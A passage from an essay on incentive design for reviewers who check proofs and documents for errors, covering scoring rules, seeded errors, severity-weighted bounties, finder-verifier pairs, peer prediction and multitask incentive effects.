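A reviewer who thinks a step is less than 20% likely to be wrong does best not to flag it, as under the bounty with a $5 penalty. But the client now also learns which flags to examine first, and a reviewer who claims to be certain loses more if the step is correct.

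The other common rule is logarithmic, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives its formula beside the quadratic one. The rule bases pay on the logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what happened. A reviewer who claimed certainty and was wrong would owe an unlimited amount, so the rule is impractical for most contracts unless the client forbids extreme answers.

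*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that ordinary scoring rules reward honesty only if people care just about their average earnings. A reviewer who dislikes risk will understate high confidence to avoid the large deductions. Rules that pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, which is how Dewan and Neligh paid the people counting dots, don't need that assumption.

The reviewer's stated confidence also must not influence the verdict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that when a forecast changes the probability of the event, no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting optimal, except when the true probability is 50%. For example, suppose a reviewer is 60% sure of a flag, but claiming 90% would sway the adjudicator and raise the chance of acceptance to 75%. Under the $20 Brier score, the honest claim earns $15.20 on average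 and the exaggerated one $15.80. The adjudicator should therefore judge each flag without seeing the reviewer's stated confidence.

### Rewarding the work behind the number

Every proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but some give people more reason to find out the truth. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) model someone who must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads, and who can first flip it as often as they like at a fixed cost per flip.

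The value of an extra flip is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number already made, so the person stops after a number of flips proportional to one over the square root of the cost per flip. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so it is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per flip. A client who wants to halve the error has to pay sixteen times as much.

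Neyman and colleagues then compare rules that pay a perfect forecaster the same on average, using an index that is proportional to the error when each flip costs little. The index is 0.253 for the best possible rule, 0.260 for the logarithmic rule and 0.279 for the Brier score. The error is therefore about 10% larger under the Brier score than under the best rule, and switching to the best rule would help about as much as raising the payment by half. This gain is modest, and few reviewers would understand the best rule's formula.

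The choice of rule matters more when errors are rare. Li and colleagues treat effort as all or nothing, assuming that a person either reads the work or relies on the average for that kind of work. They limit payments to a fixed range and find that the proper rule giving the reader the greatest advantage over the non-reader is a simple bet on whether an outcome is more or less likely than average.

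For the 40-step document, where 5% of steps are wrong, this amounts to a $20 bounty with a $1.05 penalty, which sets the reporting threshold at 5%. Someone who hasn't read the document gains nothing on average by flagging a step or by passing it, so reviewers can expect to earn money only by reading. This is consistent with the earlier figures, in which working through the document earned about $30 more than not reading it with a $1 penalty, but about $24 more with a $5 penalty.

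Reading raises a reviewer's pay much less under the Brier score than under the bet. Suppose that after reading, a reviewer thinks one in every four steps has a 20% chance of being wrong and is certain that the rest are sound. With $20 at stake on each step, reading adds 79 cents a step to the reviewer's pay under the bet and 15 cents under the Brier score.

The client therefore has two thresholds, 5% for rewarding effort and 20% for deciding which flags a specialist should examine. The client can use both by asking reviewers to state their confidence in each flag. The client then sets pay using the 5% threshold, but sends the specialist only the flags with a confidence of at least 20%, plus a random sample of the doubtful ones so that reviewers still have a reason to report honestly.

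Li and colleagues also show that when total pay is capped, adding up separate scores can lose most of the incentive. In one example, a reader can earn up to $100 for answering ten yes-or-no questions about a document. Reading it gives a 10% chance of learning each answer, and the reader guesses the rest by coin toss. If each question is worth $10, reading raises average pay by only $5. If the reader may stake the whole $100 on one question of their choice, reading raises it by about $33. In student peer grading, a rule like this rewards students most for spotting the rarer mistakes.

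However, a reviewer paid for one find would have no reason to look for a second. Li and colleagues describe later work on people who must put effort into many separate tasks, where a nearly optimal rule pays them when they get a set number right. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies such threshold rules, and also rules that add up separate scores and keep the total between zero and the budget. These sums need careful design, because limiting the total can reward dishonesty even when each separate score rewards honesty. The threshold rule resembles the bonus for finding 75% of the typos, which worked in the proofreading experiment.

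### Planted errors as paid checks

Audits, points and scoring rules all require known right answers, and the cheapest way to get them is to plant items whose answers are already known. In the audio transcription task, Ho and colleagues told workers who were offered a bonus that five of the ten clips would be checked against known answers. A client can do the same by mixing in planted errors and items known to be clean, then paying the bounty or deducting the penalty only on those.

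Seeding errors also lets the client deduct pay for misses, which nobody can count in ordinary work. Deducting $10 for each seeded error missed gives reviewers the same incentive as raising the bounty by $10, but costs the client less.

A few planted errors are too few to judge any one reviewer reliably. If the bonus requires catching four out of five, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will get it by luck 34% of the time, while one who catches 80% will get it 74% of the time. If it requires fifteen out of twenty, the chances are 13% and 80%. Twenty planted errors are too many for most documents, so the client should add up each reviewer's results over several documents.

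Planting errors also changes how the reviewer treats the natural errors. If the client adds two errors to the two already in the 40-step document, 10% of the steps are wrong instead of 5%, so a doubtful step is more likely to be wrong. A reviewer with a $5 penalty will then flag more steps, including steps the client never touched. To keep the original cut-off for flagging, the client must raise the penalty to about $10.50. A client who thinks reviewers flag too little when errors are rare can leave the penalty at $5.

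### Weighting pay by severity

If the client pays $20 for each true flag and deducts $5 for each false alarm, the nitpicker in the earlier comparison, who flagged 33 minor errors, earns $840, and the careful reader, who flagged 8, earns $440. If the client instead pays $40 for each major error and $2 for each minor one, and deducts $10 for each false alarm, the nitpicker earns $426 and the careful reader earns $576.

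These amounts also set a separate threshold for each kind of flag. A suspected major error is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 20% sure of it, but a minor one only if the reviewer is at least 83% sure.

Higher pay for major errors gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate, as it did at curl. A reviewer with a 10% chance of passing off a minor error as major gains $3.80 on average by trying. Deducting $5 for each claim that the adjudicator downgrades turns this into an average loss of about 70 cents. The deduction should be small, or reviewers will describe major errors as minor.

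### Paying for a sound clean verdict

A pure bounty pays nothing for a day spent on a correct proof, so experts will avoid work they expect to be sound or feel pressure to find something wrong in it. But paying for a verdict of "no errors" creates pressure to report nothing. If that verdict pays $60, a reviewer who has found one step that is 50% likely to be wrong must give up the $60 to flag it, and the flag earns only $7.50 on average.

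The client can avoid both problems by paying for evidence of careful reading, whatever the verdict. Suppose a reviewer gets ten documents, two of which contain a planted serious error, and earns $60 per document, or $600 in total, only if they flag both planted errors. If the reviewer catches each planted error 40% of the time when skimming and 80% of the time when working through the documents, they will earn an average of $96 by skimming and $384 by working through. The difference is about $29 per document, slightly more than the $25 value that the earlier reviewer placed on the extra hour. A careful reviewer would still lose the fee about one time in three, so a client might prefer to guarantee part of it.

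Financial auditors face the same difficulty. They must question doubtful figures in a company's accounts, but most warning signs have innocent explanations. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019) replicated an earlier study and found that evaluators reward staff whose appropriate scepticism uncovers a misstatement and penalise staff whose equally appropriate scepticism uncovers nothing. An attempt to reduce this bias failed.

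Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, tested the effect of rewarding costly scepticism, their term for a justified inquiry that takes time and money and finds no error. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes the three experiments, in which participants read a scenario containing a warning sign. In the first two, some participants first read that they had previously been rewarded for costly scepticism.

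| Participants | What the researchers told some of them | Effect on acting on the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 112 practising auditors | They had received a reward | Less likely to act |
| 36 practising auditors | They had received a reward | Less likely to act |
| 52 accounting graduate students | They had received a reward | More likely to act |
| 71 accounting students | Their supervisor consistently supported costly scepticism | More likely to act, by a larger margin |

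In a questionnaire, the practising auditors said the reward had surprised them. Joe Brazel, the lead author, says the auditors reasoned they had been lucky and "decided to quit while they were ahead". The students had not yet learned to expect punishment for a fruitless inquiry, so the reward encouraged them.

Every scenario contained a warning sign, so the experiments can't show whether the students became better at recognising trouble or only more willing to report it. Participants were also reacting to a story, not to money of their own. Still, rewards backfired twice among professionals, which suggests that an occasional bonus for a conscientious but fruitless search is a bad idea. The contract should always include a fee for careful reading. The researchers' survey found a similar condition among audit supervisors, who were more likely to reward costly scepticism if their own supervisors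 encouraged it.

### A finder and a verifier

With a single threshold, the client can reduce missed errors only by accepting more false alarms. Two people can do better if one flags freely and the other checks the flags. In the 40-step document, a finder with a d' of 1.5 and a $1 penalty flags about 1.6 real errors and 9 sound steps. An independent verifier with a d' of 2.5 and a neutral criterion then accepts as errors 89% of the real errors and 11% of the sound steps.

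| | Real errors reported, of 2 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, $5 penalty | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Finder with a $1 penalty, then verifier | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from the verifier's better judgement. One person with a d' of 2.5 who checked the whole document alone under a $5 penalty would do about as well, with 1.5 errors and 1.2 false alarms. Splitting the work helps because the verifier has to study only about 11 of the 40 steps closely. CriticGPT and the contractors who deleted its spurious comments divided the work in the same way.

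If a missed error costs $250 and settling each surviving flag costs $50, as before, the pair is cheaper than the single reviewer only when the verifier's check costs less than about $13 per flag. Confirming that a particular inequality fails may well cost less than that, but reconstructing half the proof to understand an objection will cost more.

The verifier needs a payment rule too. Since about 85% of the finder's flags are wrong, equal pay for every right verdict would tempt the verifier to reject everything unread. The client can mix in test flags with known answers and, on those, pay four times as much for accepting a real error as for rejecting a mistaken flag. The verifier then earns more on average by accepting any flag that has more than a 20% chance of being right. The verifier should not earn anything that depends on the number of flags accepted, especially from the finder.

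All these figures assume that the finder's and verifier's errors are independent, so the verifier is no more likely to misjudge a step because the finder misjudged it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows how much this matters with a coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value. Seeing one head raises the probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3. If two experts each see a different flip and both report 2/3, their combined estimate should be 3/4. If they saw the same flip, it should stay at 2/3, because the second expert adds no information.

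When two reviewers both distrust a step because of its unusual notation, their judgments are not independent. The sound steps that reach the verifier are the ones that looked wrong to the finder, and some will look wrong to anybody. If the verifier accepts 30% of the objections to these steps instead of 11%, false alarms rise from 1 to 2.7 per document. The judgments are also less independent if the verifier reads the finder's persuasive explanation first, if both learned the subject from the same teacher, or if both are versions of the same AI model. A client can reduce this dependence by choosing people with different training and asking the verifier to judge the step before reading the objection.

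Some evidence supports using a second reviewer at the finding stage. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a laboratory mammogram task in which two observers together missed fewer rare cancers than one. They also cite an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when different observers searched for different kinds. By analogy, one finder could check a proof's calculations while another checks its citations.

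### When nobody can settle the answer

In research mathematics, there may be no adjudicator who knows whether a step is wrong. Peer prediction doesn't need one, because it pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts a colleague's report on the same item. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) builds such payments from strictly proper scoring rules.

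Suppose 30% of the claims in a set of documents are wrong, and each reviewer gets a bad impression of 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones. A reviewer with a bad impression of a claim should expect a colleague to share it with a probability of 64%. After a good impression, the probability that the colleague has a bad one is 16%. The client treats the report "wrong" as a 64% forecast that the colleague will also report "wrong", and the report "sound" as a 16% forecast. Once the colleague reports, the client pays the reviewer $10 times the forecast's Brier score, defined so that higher is better. If the colleague is honest, a false report lowers the reviewer's pay by $2.31 on average, so the reviewer does best to be honest too.

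Laziness is also the best reply to laziness, and it pays better:

| What both reviewers do | Average pay per claim |
|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | $8.36 |
| Call every claim sound without reading | $9.74 |
| Call every claim wrong without reading | $8.72 |

Two reviewers who know each other could agree to call every claim sound, and two strangers might end up doing the same without planning it. The client can counter this by paying reviewers only for how much more often they agree on the same claim than on two different claims. In the example, honest reviewers agree 78% of the time on the same claim and 57% of the time on different claims, so they are paid for the difference of 21 points. Reviewers who call everything sound always agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. Reviewers can still cheat by agreeing to flag every claim that has an easily spotted feature, such as a long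 formula.

Shared blind spots are harder to remove because they arise without any coordination between reviewers. If a reviewer notices a subtle flaw and thinks a colleague has only a 15% chance of seeing it, reporting the claim as wrong earns about $6.30 on average, and calling it sound earns about $8.70. Reporting the flaw therefore costs the reviewer about $2.40 on average, even though clients hire experts to catch exactly this kind of error.

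There is little experimental evidence on how people respond to payments like these. The proofreading bonus depended on what other workers had found, but the workers could not easily coordinate. According to Ho and colleagues, four of the schemes that Shaw and colleagues compared tied pay to performance, and only the one that punished workers for disagreeing with others led to performance significantly different from the control group's. A client who uses peer payments can at least mix in seeded errors and clean items to identify reviewers who always agree but miss the planted errors.

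### What pay on one measure takes from the rest

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides time among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for results on the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others. When the neglected tasks matter enough, the best contract may be a flat wage, even if a bonus would improve work on the measurable ones.

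Besides finding wrong steps, a reviewer has to judge whether the definitions match the claim in the abstract, whether the result is worth having and how the authors might repair the argument. Seeded errors don't test these judgements. Suppose the client values error-finding and judgement each at $100 times the square root of the hours spent on it, and a reviewer on a flat fee spends three hours on each. The review is worth about $346. If a bounty leads the reviewer to spend all six hours looking for errors, the reviewer finds more of them and the value of that work rises from $173 to $245, but the value of the judgement work falls from $173 to zero, so the review is worth $101 less. The reviewer would have to spend twelve hours on errors alone to make up the difference.

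If the planted errors are all slips in algebra, reviewers may look for those and neglect other kinds. Planting varied errors helps, as does setting the bounty low enough that professional pride still motivates reviewers.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs by how easily the employer can measure them. A client could pay a finder and a verifier largely by results, and pay another expert a flat fee for the overall assessment. That expert would have no financial reason to report a misnumbered equation, or to keep quiet about an unnecessary theorem.
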